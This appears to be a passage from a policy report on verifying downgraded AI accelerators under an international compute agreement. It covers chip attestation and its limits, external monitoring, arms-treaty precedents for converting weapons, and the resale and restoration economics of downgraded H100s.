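2. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks the firmware's signature, and the chip records measurements of its firmware and settings. These are hashes, short numbers that change if anything in the measured data changes.
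3. The inspector sends a random number, which prevents the owner from replaying an old report. The chip signs this number together with the measurements.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values for the approved configuration.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes tests of this process on an H200 in a server with an Intel processor. The system's checks added only about 1 percent to the time. The server was a pre-production model with a different Intel root key, so Intel's standard software could not verify its reports. Every attestation depends on a root key that someone has to vouch for. If NVIDIA holds the key, China would have to trust an American company to say which chips are genuine.

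Attestation would be particularly useful for a firmware cap. The uncapped firmware that NVIDIA released before the agreement also carries a valid signature, so secure boot alone would accept it. An attestation report would reveal the old version, and rollback protection, which prevents a chip from returning to earlier firmware, would block it. The H100 has both features, although CNAS's warning about physical access also applies to its rollback protection.

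It is less clear how much attestation could reveal about a hardware downgrade. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) describes the H100's attestation report as proof of the GPU's "secure state", which leaves open whether the report covers the fuse pattern, the amount of memory or the state of the links. If the report covers only firmware, an intact chip and one with half its blocks disabled could produce the same report. Negotiators would need NVIDIA to list what each measurement covers, and might have to ask for new measurements.

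According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts traffic between itself and the main processor but doesn't protect data in HBM or traffic over NVLink. An attestation report that one chip is running approved firmware therefore doesn't establish what a group of chips is doing together.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware defeated some commercial attestation schemes at low cost. According to Monfared and colleagues, NVIDIA responded that advanced physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. That limit is reasonable for a cloud service in a guarded building, but under a treaty, the party with physical access is the one inspectors suspect. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign false reports, so a valid signature is good evidence only if inspectors also know that nobody has tampered with the chip.

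Attestation is also better at detecting a reversal than at preventing one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a credible promise about future use must hold even against an owner who openly disables the mechanism. A government leaving an agreement wouldn't care that its chips had stopped sending valid reports. The other parties would know at once, but they would have only as long to respond as it took to restore the chips.

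### When stronger mechanisms could be ready

According to Ansari, a January 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If the companies had started immediately, they would finish between mid-2029 and early 2032.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give separate estimates for designing and implementing each mechanism.

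| Mechanism | Estimate in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Slow network equipment around pods | 1–2 years |
| Firmware operating licences on current chips | 1–3 years |
| Trusted execution, which isolates approved programs and supports attestation | 1–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips, seals and cameras | 1–5 years |
| Firmware that allows only approved functions | 2–5 years |
| A guarantee processor in a secure enclosure | 2–5 years |
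| Link limits built into new chips | 3–5 years |

For these ranges, Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. They also think firmware licences on current chips are very unlikely to withstand attack by a state, although cameras and other tamper-evident measures might make the licences effective.

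Two years later, the low end of several of the time ranges has passed without an effort on that scale. In April 2026, Ansari said attestation that could resist a state still needed research and development. Ansari thinks tamper-evident hardware, which shows if someone has interfered with it, is a more realistic standard than hardware nobody can break into.

NVIDIA's B100, which followed the H100, adds encryption for HBM and NVLink, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. This closes two gaps, but only on chips that have the encryption built in.

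Some recent work puts the measuring equipment outside the chip, where the owner's firmware can't alter it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a GPU draws during permitted work and trained a model to flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short recordings of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with permitted inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

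The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a second check before acting on one. More seriously, if the operator secretly trains a model during the reference recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of trouble. For a downgrade, inspectors could make the recording on their own server after confirming the cap, but nobody seems to have tested whether the method can detect a lifted cap.

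*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring a cluster's links with taps on every cable that leaves it. The taps record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash and check it in a private facility. This could help inspectors confirm that a pod was sending text and not training updates. The design uses passive splitters in the optical fibres and needs no processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

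### Combining the three checks

A physical check, a test under the inspectors' control and sealed firmware would together cover much more than any one of them alone. Inspectors would first confirm, by eye or with an X-ray, that the parts declared removed were missing. They would then test the module in their own server with reference firmware. The test could catch substitutions that a quick scan might miss, such as an H100 whose two remaining memory stacks had been replaced by larger ones.

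Before returning the module, the inspectors would load the agreed firmware, save a signed report of its measurements and seal the module against tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that if secure boot is tamper-evident, it could ensure that a chip runs system software that enforces agreed rules. The same method could enforce a speed cap. On later visits, inspectors would examine the seal, request a new report and repeat the test on a random sample.

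The two sides might also disagree about who should build the seal and the security hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect commercial designs to fall short, because manufacturers hurry to release new chips and buyers can't easily judge their security. They suggest that each bloc could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them hard to open. Another of their suggestions is to pass everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. In their example, such duplication raises the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

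The combination would protect some downgrades better than others. For missing memory, the physical check provides most of the assurance, and a broken seal or forged report would not restore the missing stacks. Blocks disabled by fuses depend more on the test, and a firmware cap depends almost entirely on the seal and the chip's security.

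## Weapons converted instead of scrapped under arms treaties

Governments have argued about when an altered weapon counts as harmless, a question they have not yet had to settle for downgraded chips. Two arms treaties let a state alter military hardware and keep it instead of destroying it. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, this led to a dispute that seems to have continued after the treaty ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had much stricter conversion rules, and states converted 23 weapons plants under them.

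### Taking launchers and bombers off the count

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and to 800 launchers and heavy bombers. A launcher is a silo for a land-based missile or a tube for a submarine's missile, and an empty one still counted towards the 800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), a weapon counted until its owner converted or eliminated it under the rules in the treaty's Protocol. Those rules were "far less demanding" than those in the original START treaty.

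*New START controversies* (2018), by the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, explains how conversion worked under the treaty. The owner had to make a launcher incapable of launching missiles, or a bomber incapable of using nuclear arms. For submarine tubes, the owner could choose among several procedures in the treaty's Protocol, such as narrowing or shortening the tube until it could no longer hold the owner's smallest missile, or removing critical components. The owner had to do the work in a way that let the other side confirm the result, and had to give a demonstration if the method was ambiguous. But Podvig points out that the treaty did not require the demonstration to convince the other side.

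As Podvig understands it, the treaty left out more specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START. The looser wording left gaps. The United States removed the gas generators from its own launch tubes, but a reader replying to Podvig noted that the launchers for Russia's RSM-54 missile have none, and asked what Russia would have to remove instead.

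### Fifty-six tubes and 41 bombers

In February 2018, the deadline for meeting the limits, Russia announced that it had completed its reductions. It said the United States had reached its total partly by converting launchers and bombers in a way Russia could not confirm. The Russian Foreign Ministry later gave the numbers as 56 Trident II launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers.

American figures support both numbers. The navy's 14 Trident submarines each had 24 tubes, and Podvig reports that the United States converted four on each:

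14 × 24 − 14 × 4 = 280

That is exactly the number of Trident II launchers in U.S. government data for March 2019. For the bombers, the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* also reports 41 converted B-52Hs, which left 66 nuclear bombers of two types. With 454 land-based launchers, the American total came to:

454 + 280 + 66 = 800

The United States was therefore exactly at the limit. If the 97 converted weapons had still counted, it would have been 97 over.

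The two governments mostly agreed on what the Americans had done to the tubes but disagreed about whether it was enough. According to Podvig, who pieced the story together by asking around, technicians removed the gas generator that ejects the missile and bolted the tube's cover shut. Russia objected that someone could put the generator back and unbolt the cover. By Podvig's account, the United States replied that the treaty didn't explicitly require an irreversible conversion, and that Russia could use its inspection rights to check the tubes for as long as the treaty was in force.

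Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point and the United States should pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. After a reader sent him the Protocol's list of procedures, he conceded that removing the gas generator was permitted and that Russia's case might be weaker than he had thought.

He knew less about the bombers but guessed that their conversion was also reversible. As he understands it, the main difference between a nuclear and a conventional bomber is a socket that connects the weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the aircraft. It is hard to verify that this equipment is absent. A converted B-52H also still works as a bomber and can carry conventional cruise missiles, so it is more like a downgraded chip than a sealed tube is.

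Russia had a smaller complaint about four "training silos" at American missile bases. These were replicas that could not launch a missile, so the United States did not count them, although it had reported them under the original START. Podvig largely sided with the United States on this and thought a visit could settle it.

The military stakes were modest. Podvig thought the United States could add many warheads to its existing missiles with or without the converted tubes. But the dispute strained relations. In spring 2018, a senior Russian diplomat said the two sides could discuss extending the treaty only once the United States returned to full compliance. That October, Russia's Foreign Ministry called the alleged breach "unacceptable", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty* (2018).

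Podvig mentions only one attempt at a compromise. Earlier, in 2017, the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but never issued it. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, as the Congressional Research Service notes in a later edition of its report, but did not settle the dispute. Within months, Russia was again complaining of the "unilateral exclusion" of the same 56 launchers and 41 bombers, according to Space War's *Russia publishes nuclear arms numbers, accuses US of misleading data*.

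By then, the American argument about inspections had become much weaker. Both sides had stopped on-site inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. From the end of that month it stopped sending notifications, including those about conversions, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer would not have restored inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026, and there seems to be no public record of an agreement on the tubes or the bombers.

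### Chemical plants turned to peaceful use

The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to destroy their chemical weapons plants, but allowed them to request permission to convert a plant to peaceful use. According to the convention's text, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, a converted plant must be "not more capable of being reconverted" into a weapons plant than any other peaceful facility that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous substances, such as the nerve agent sarin. Conversion doesn't have to be irreversible. Requiring that would be pointless, since a determined state could use many ordinary chemical plants to make weapons.

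The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, publishes the conditions for converting a weapons plant in an annex to the convention, *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. The owner must destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary ones. The converted plant may not make or use Schedule 1 chemicals, or the somewhat less dangerous ones in Schedule 2. A request to convert a plant must explain how the owner will avoid keeping a standby capability to make weapons.

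| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the plant and recommend measures | Within 90 days of the request |
| Member states decide on the request | After up to 90 days of consultation if any state objects |
| Owner and inspectors conclude an agreement for the plant | Within 90 days of approval, and before any conversion work |
| Owner submits detailed plans | At least 180 days before the work |
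| The organisation's Executive Council and the owner agree on the conversion and inspection plans | At least 60 days before the work |
| Inspectors have unimpeded access at any time | For 10 years after certified completion |

Inspectors also attend the work itself. After the ten years, the Executive Council decides what further checks the plant needs.

The annex has a separate rule for states that temporarily converted production plants into plants for destroying weapons. Restarting weapons production at a converted plant had to take at least as long as restarting it at a plant that was closed and under maintenance. The owner still had to destroy the converted plant afterwards.

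Fourteen states declared 97 production plants and had destroyed or converted all of them by the end of 2018, according to the United Nations. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, reports that they destroyed 74 and converted 23, and that seven of the converted plants remained under monitoring. These totals show that states were willing to accept strict conditions to keep a useful plant. They are weaker evidence that the conversions were hard to reverse, because few of these governments may have wanted to reverse them.

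### Rules a chip agreement could copy

The United States converted its launch tubes by a method that Russia had not accepted, and the two countries argued about it only after the work was done. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the owner could not start conversion until both the method and the inspections had been agreed. Agreeing on these in advance would matter even more for chips, because if technicians altered a million accelerators by a disputed method, they might have to handle all of them again. An agreement on chips would also need a procedure for each type of accelerator, to avoid the problem of the missing gas generator.

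The parties could try each procedure on a sample first. The United States could hardly have given Russia a Trident submarine to experiment on, but it could give China a hundred downgraded H100s, worth about $3.1 million at 2025 prices when intact, for Chinese engineers to try to restore. But both countries would own chips with the same downgrade, so a team that found a way to reverse it might keep the method secret and use it on its own stock. It would therefore help to have independent researchers test the chips too, with a reward for publishing what they find.

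A trial could also start with older accelerators. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. Trying conversion on A100s before H100s would follow the same pattern.

A treaty should define "incapable" in a way that inspectors can test. The dispute over the tubes might have been easier to settle if the treaty had said how many weeks of work a tube should need before it could launch a missile again. For chips, negotiators could set the minimum time that a well-equipped team must need to restore a dangerous number of them, such as the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. Twelve large repair firms could finish that many ordinary repairs in about ten days, so they would need six months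 if each restoration took about 18 times as much work.

Estimates of how long it takes to reverse a downgrade should assume that the team already knows the method, because a government could do the research in secret before leaving the agreement. By that standard, fuses on the A100's die would do badly, since the known attack on them takes at most two days per card. Negotiators could also set a minimum cost for reversal, but it would probably deter companies more than governments. The estimates would need regular review, as new methods could make a downgrade easier to reverse.

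The chemical convention's test, which compares converted plants with ordinary ones, would be stricter. The natural comparison for a downgraded accelerator is a consumer graphics card that the agreement doesn't restrict. Nobody can turn such a card into an H100 without replacing the processor, so an H100 with a firmware cap or blown fuses would fail the test. An H100 with a physically destroyed memory interface might come close to passing. The question doesn't arise under MIRI's draft, which counts decommissioned chips as functional until inspectors certify their destruction.

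Inspection rights after the conversion matter most when the conversion is reversible. The American argument about the tubes was reasonable while Russian inspectors could visit, but the covers were just as easy to unbolt after the visits stopped. Ten years of access, as in the chemical convention, would cover most of an accelerator's working life. A government could still withdraw its consent, so the parties should choose a downgrade that gives them enough time to respond if inspections end suddenly.

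### Millions of chips with commercial owners

Chemical weapons inspectors could visit each declared production plant up to four times a year, a maximum of 388 visits across all 97 plants. Checking each of the 15.7 million accelerators that Epoch AI traced to their owners four times a year would take almost 63 million checks. Inspectors would have to rely on random samples, which do not suit a treaty in which each side expects to account for every item. Planning could take less effort, because one procedure could cover every accelerator of the same type, whereas each chemical plant needed its own.

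That uniformity also makes a mistake more dangerous, because one firmware flaw could let someone restore every chip of a type, whereas the navy would have to refit its 14 submarines one by one.

Another difficulty is that an accelerator has no obvious equivalent of a chemical plant's specialised equipment. A plant's owner could destroy the reactors built for nerve agents and keep the ordinary ones, but an accelerator uses the same tensor cores for banned training and permitted inference. The nearest equivalent is probably the fast links between pods, which most text services can do without.

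A sealed launch tube earns nothing, and only the navy could put it back into use. Accelerators belong mostly to companies, which can rent them out, sell them or move them to another country. A restored chip would be worth more than a downgraded one, so a company might break the rules for profit without any order from its government. Converted chemical plants also do commercial work, but their owners had to destroy the equipment that would have let them quickly resume making weapons. The owner of a downgraded accelerator might still have all the valuable parts, and the temptation to restore it would depend partly on how much the chip could earn while downgraded.

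## What a downgraded accelerator is still worth

Judging by the prices of weaker chips, a moderately downgraded H100 might keep a third to two-fifths of the value of an intact one. That is enough to make most downgraded chips worth running, but it also gives a private owner a good reason to restore them. Scarcity strengthens both incentives, and accelerators were very scarce in 2026.

### Old chips in the 2026 shortage

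The H100 first shipped in 2022, and in November 2026 it rented for about as much as it had two years earlier. Rents started at about $4.70 an hour and passed $8 in the early rush to train models, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. They fell as supply caught up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts one-year contracts at a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and at $2.35 by March 2026. Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that an index from the data firm Silicon Data stood at about $3.11 in November 2026, nearly 60 percent higher than a year earlier. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) gives $3.06 for the same index in September 2024.

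These figures depend on what each index measures. In mid-October, one index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Most rentals use privately negotiated contracts, so advertised prices are only a rough guide.

Rents for the A100 rose too. CoreWeave, which rents out NVIDIA chips, reported that prices for its A100 and H100 generations rose 30 to 50 percent in one quarter (Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026)). But in Sarı (2026), *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted price for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026 despite the shortage, while the price for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

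SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to demand for AI agents and for generated images and video. Expensive memory also made new servers so costly that some operators delayed or abandoned their plans. According to Sing Tao Daily, another possible cause is that lenders now lend less against chips, so companies that would have bought them rent instead. If so, rents overstate what owning a chip is worth.

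Purchase prices are harder to establish. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a seller's page, lists new H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, close to the 2025 price of $31,000. But few customers were paying that much. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from a Washington think tank, counts 791,000 sales of H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 but only 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, even though cloud companies had rented out nearly all of theirs. It lists the American online price of an H200 as $30,000 to $34,000.

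Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found asking prices for used 40-gigabyte A100s ranging from $2,000 on an auction site, according to one buyer, to about $7,800 from a refurbisher. Laurent warns against inferring a general discount from such figures.

### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, which for AI chips is usually five or six years, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit. In January 2025, Meta raised its estimate of most of its servers' useful life to 5.5 years, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*).

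The investor Michael Burry thinks these periods are too long. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal (2026) describes both positions in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* and points out that an old chip can still work without having earned back its cost.

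The evidence on how long the hardware lasts is better. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. At one American research centre, staff replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. Industry sources gave Reuters a figure of two to five years, but that is only the time before a heavily used chip needs a repair.

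For an agreement, a chip's physical life matters more than its accounting life. A downgrade may have to hold for eight or nine years, and destroying a new chip gives up that many years of possible use.

### What buyers pay for weaker versions

The H20, NVIDIA's export version of the H100, is the nearest thing to a downgraded accelerator with a market price. Reuters reported in May 2025 that it had sold for $10,000 to $12,000, about a third of the H100's price. It had slightly more memory than the H100 but only 15 percent of its arithmetic speed, so buyers paid more than twice as much per unit of TPP as they would have for an H100. A price based on TPP alone would have been far too low.

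The H100 and H200 have almost the same computing speed, so the difference in their rents gives a rough value for memory. On 7 September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and an H200 for $4.56, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H100 rented for 72 percent as much, with 70 percent of the memory bandwidth and 57 percent of the capacity. If rent kept falling in line with bandwidth, an H100 with two of its five memory stacks left would rent for about 40 percent as much as an intact one.

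That extrapolates a long way from one comparison, and the gap between the two chips' rents changes quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, citing the investment firm a16z, that H200 rents rose 160 percent between January and October 2026, while H100 rents rose only 35 percent.

The H20's price is an imperfect guide for several reasons:

- NVIDIA sold it new, with full software support, whereas a downgraded chip would be used and possibly without a warranty.
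- Chinese customers could not legally buy the full version, so they may have paid more than they would have in an open market. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) cites reports that black-market prices for restricted chips in China more than doubled in the first half of 2026.
- The H20 kept its memory and fast links, so its price says little about a chip that has lost either.

Under a worldwide agreement, nobody could legally buy an unrestricted H100, which might raise the price of downgraded ones. Buyers might also pay extra for a chip they thought they could restore.

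### Uses that survive each downgrade

The next table applies the earlier calculations to ordinary work. The entries are judgements because the effect depends on the program and the size of the cut.

| Downgrade | Work that mostly survives | Work that suffers most |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks removed | Small language models, simulations with little data, teaching | Large models, long conversations, simulations that read a lot of data |
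| Fast links disabled | Anything that fits on one chip | Large sparse models, simulations spread over many chips |
| Computing blocks disabled | Writing text for a few dozen users, data-heavy simulations, teaching | Training, long prompts, rendering |
| 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic disabled | Most scientific computing, teaching | Nearly all AI work, apart from writing text for a few users |

An accelerator is still useful for teaching after almost any downgrade, because students mostly need a chip that runs standard software, even slowly. Its usefulness for scientific computing depends more on the type of downgrade. Memory speed limits many simulations, so losing half of an H100's computing blocks might barely slow them, but losing memory stacks would slow them noticeably.

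Most of these chips are poorly suited to graphics even before a downgrade. The H100 has no display output and lacks the ray-tracing circuits that NVIDIA builds into its graphics cards. A downgraded workstation card such as the RTX Pro 6000 would keep much more of its value for designers and film studios.

People still buy fairly weak accelerators such as the V100. It dates from 2017 but can still run some mid-sized language models, and the 32-gigabyte version recently began to sell at a premium of about $200 (*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026)). An H100 with two memory stacks left also has 32 gigabytes, but its memory is faster and it does arithmetic much faster. It should be worth at least as much as a V100 if its software works.

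Software support could be a problem. Zeoli notes that NVIDIA's programming software stopped supporting the V100's generation in August 2025. A downgraded chip might need special drivers from the start, and NVIDIA would have little commercial reason to maintain them for a decade, though an agreement could require it to.

### Electricity and space

Each chip in a DGX H100 server accounts for up to about 1.3 kilowatts of power. Assuming electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 30 percent extra for cooling, each chip costs about 17 cents an hour to power, or $1,450 a year. If a downgraded H100 rented for 40 percent of the November index price, it would earn $1.24 an hour, about seven times the cost of its power. The rent would also have to cover the building, the network and the staff.

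With a much deeper cut, the owner would probably lose money by running the chip. Under MIRI's draft, the chips in a large data centre would escape monitoring only if each were cut to about 1.6 percent of an H100's capacity. If rent fell in proportion, such a chip would earn 5 cents an hour. It would draw less power than an intact one, but the server's fans and conventional processors would still need power.

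A speed cap can make a chip cheaper to run, because chips become less efficient near their top speed. Removing memory or links saves little power by comparison, since the processor still runs at full speed whenever it has work to do.

Where data centres can't get more electricity, the bigger cost of running an old chip is the rent that a new chip could have earned with the same power. A Blackwell accelerator in an NVL72 rack uses about 1.7 kilowatts. The table is based on the assumptions that it rents for $6.75 an hour, as a B200 did in September, and that the downgraded H100 draws as much power as an intact one.

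| Chip | Rent per hour | Rent per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell in an NVL72 rack | $6.75 | $4.05 |
| Intact H100 | $3.28 | $2.57 |
| Downgraded H100, at 40 percent of the rent | $1.31 | $1.03 |

An owner who could buy Blackwell chips would earn about four times as much from the same electricity, and would probably scrap the downgraded H100s. If an agreement had stopped the sale of new accelerators, the owner would keep the H100s running.

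### An illustrative case of reversal

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and loses 35 percent of its value each year. After three years it is worth:

$30,000 × 0.65³ = $8,240

If the downgraded version keeps 40 percent of the full version's value, it is worth about $3,300, so restoring it would add about $4,940. The larger of the two Shenzhen repair firms charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair. At those prices, a private owner would gain between $2,140 and $3,540 per chip.

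At the higher repair price, the owner would break even if reversal succeeded 74 percent of the time and ruined the chip otherwise. If inspectors caught one restored chip in ten, a fine would need to exceed about $21,000 to $35,000 per chip to outweigh the gain, which is several times what the chip was worth. Losing the right to operate a data centre would probably deter a company more than a fine.

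The repair price is only a proxy for the cost of reversing a downgrade. Once somebody has found a flaw, lifting a firmware cap costs almost nothing, so nearly the whole $4,940 is profit. Replacing HBM stacks would probably cost much more than an ordinary repair, perhaps enough that reversal would not be worthwhile for a company.

The assumed rate of decline also matters. Thirty-five percent a year is faster than the accounts of most large technology companies imply, since a six-year life would leave the chip with half its value after three years. It is also somewhat faster than the historical trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found that, for the kinds of chip used in machine-learning research, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, so the price of a given speed fell by about 28 percent a year. In the 2026 shortage, values hardly fell. In October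 of that year, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

| Loss of value per year | Intact chip after three years | Downgraded chip | Owner's gain after a $2,800 repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3,750 | $1,500 | −$550 |
| 35% | $8,240 | $3,300 | $2,140 |
| 20% | $15,360 | $6,140 | $6,420 |
| None | $30,000 | $12,000 | $15,200 |

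A government preparing to break an agreement would not base its decision on this table, because it would want the computing power itself, which it could no longer buy legally. Restoring the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used would cost about $5.7 million at the higher repair price, which is trivial for a large state. A downgrade that costs more to reverse than the chip is worth will therefore stop most companies, but only technical difficulty, delay or the risk of discovery can stop a state.

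### Whether obsolescence makes destruction cheap

One argument for destroying surplus chips is that they will soon be worth little anyway, because hardware improves quickly and the total stock grows fast. CoreWeave (2026) reports that racks of NVIDIA's newest chips, Vera Rubin, processed 4.8 times as many tokens as the previous generation's racks in one customer's first work on them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, all the chips that existed three years ago would make up only about 6 percent of today's capacity, and destroying them would hardly affect AI services.

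That argument assumes factories keep producing better chips. An agreement that destroyed old accelerators while companies freely bought new ones would achieve very little, so it would almost certainly have to limit production as well. The existing chips would then be the only ones available, apart from any new ones the agreement allowed, and they would lose value mainly through wear.

The 2026 shortage gives some idea of what would happen. Customers who could not get enough new chips turned to old ones, and a16z found that rents for every model it tracked were 9 to 143 percent higher than if values had fallen steadily over six years. Scarcity also raised the price of weaker hardware. Consumer graphics cards rose 35 percent in price in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

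But an agreement would change demand. According to SemiAnalysis, H100s stayed in demand partly because they can offer the best value for training, and an agreement would ban the largest training runs. IFP cites a forecast that running models would account for up to two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, so most of the demand might remain. Demand could still fall if developers stopped releasing better models and customers lost interest, or if investors stopped funding services that lose money. CoreWeave lost $709 million in the same quarter that it raised its prices.

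The reply to the obsolescence argument seems stronger than the argument itself, because a limit on chips makes little sense without a limit on production. But it does not settle the case for downgrading, because when chips are scarce, a downgraded chip is worth restoring as well as keeping, as the last row of the reversal table shows.

The values in that table also give a rough price for avoiding the risk that someone restores the downgraded chips. For 100,000 chips that lose 35 percent of their value a year, destruction after three years costs the owners about $330 million more than downgrading does. If the chips lose no value, the difference is $1.2 billion. Governments could pay the owners that difference as compensation and have the chips crushed.
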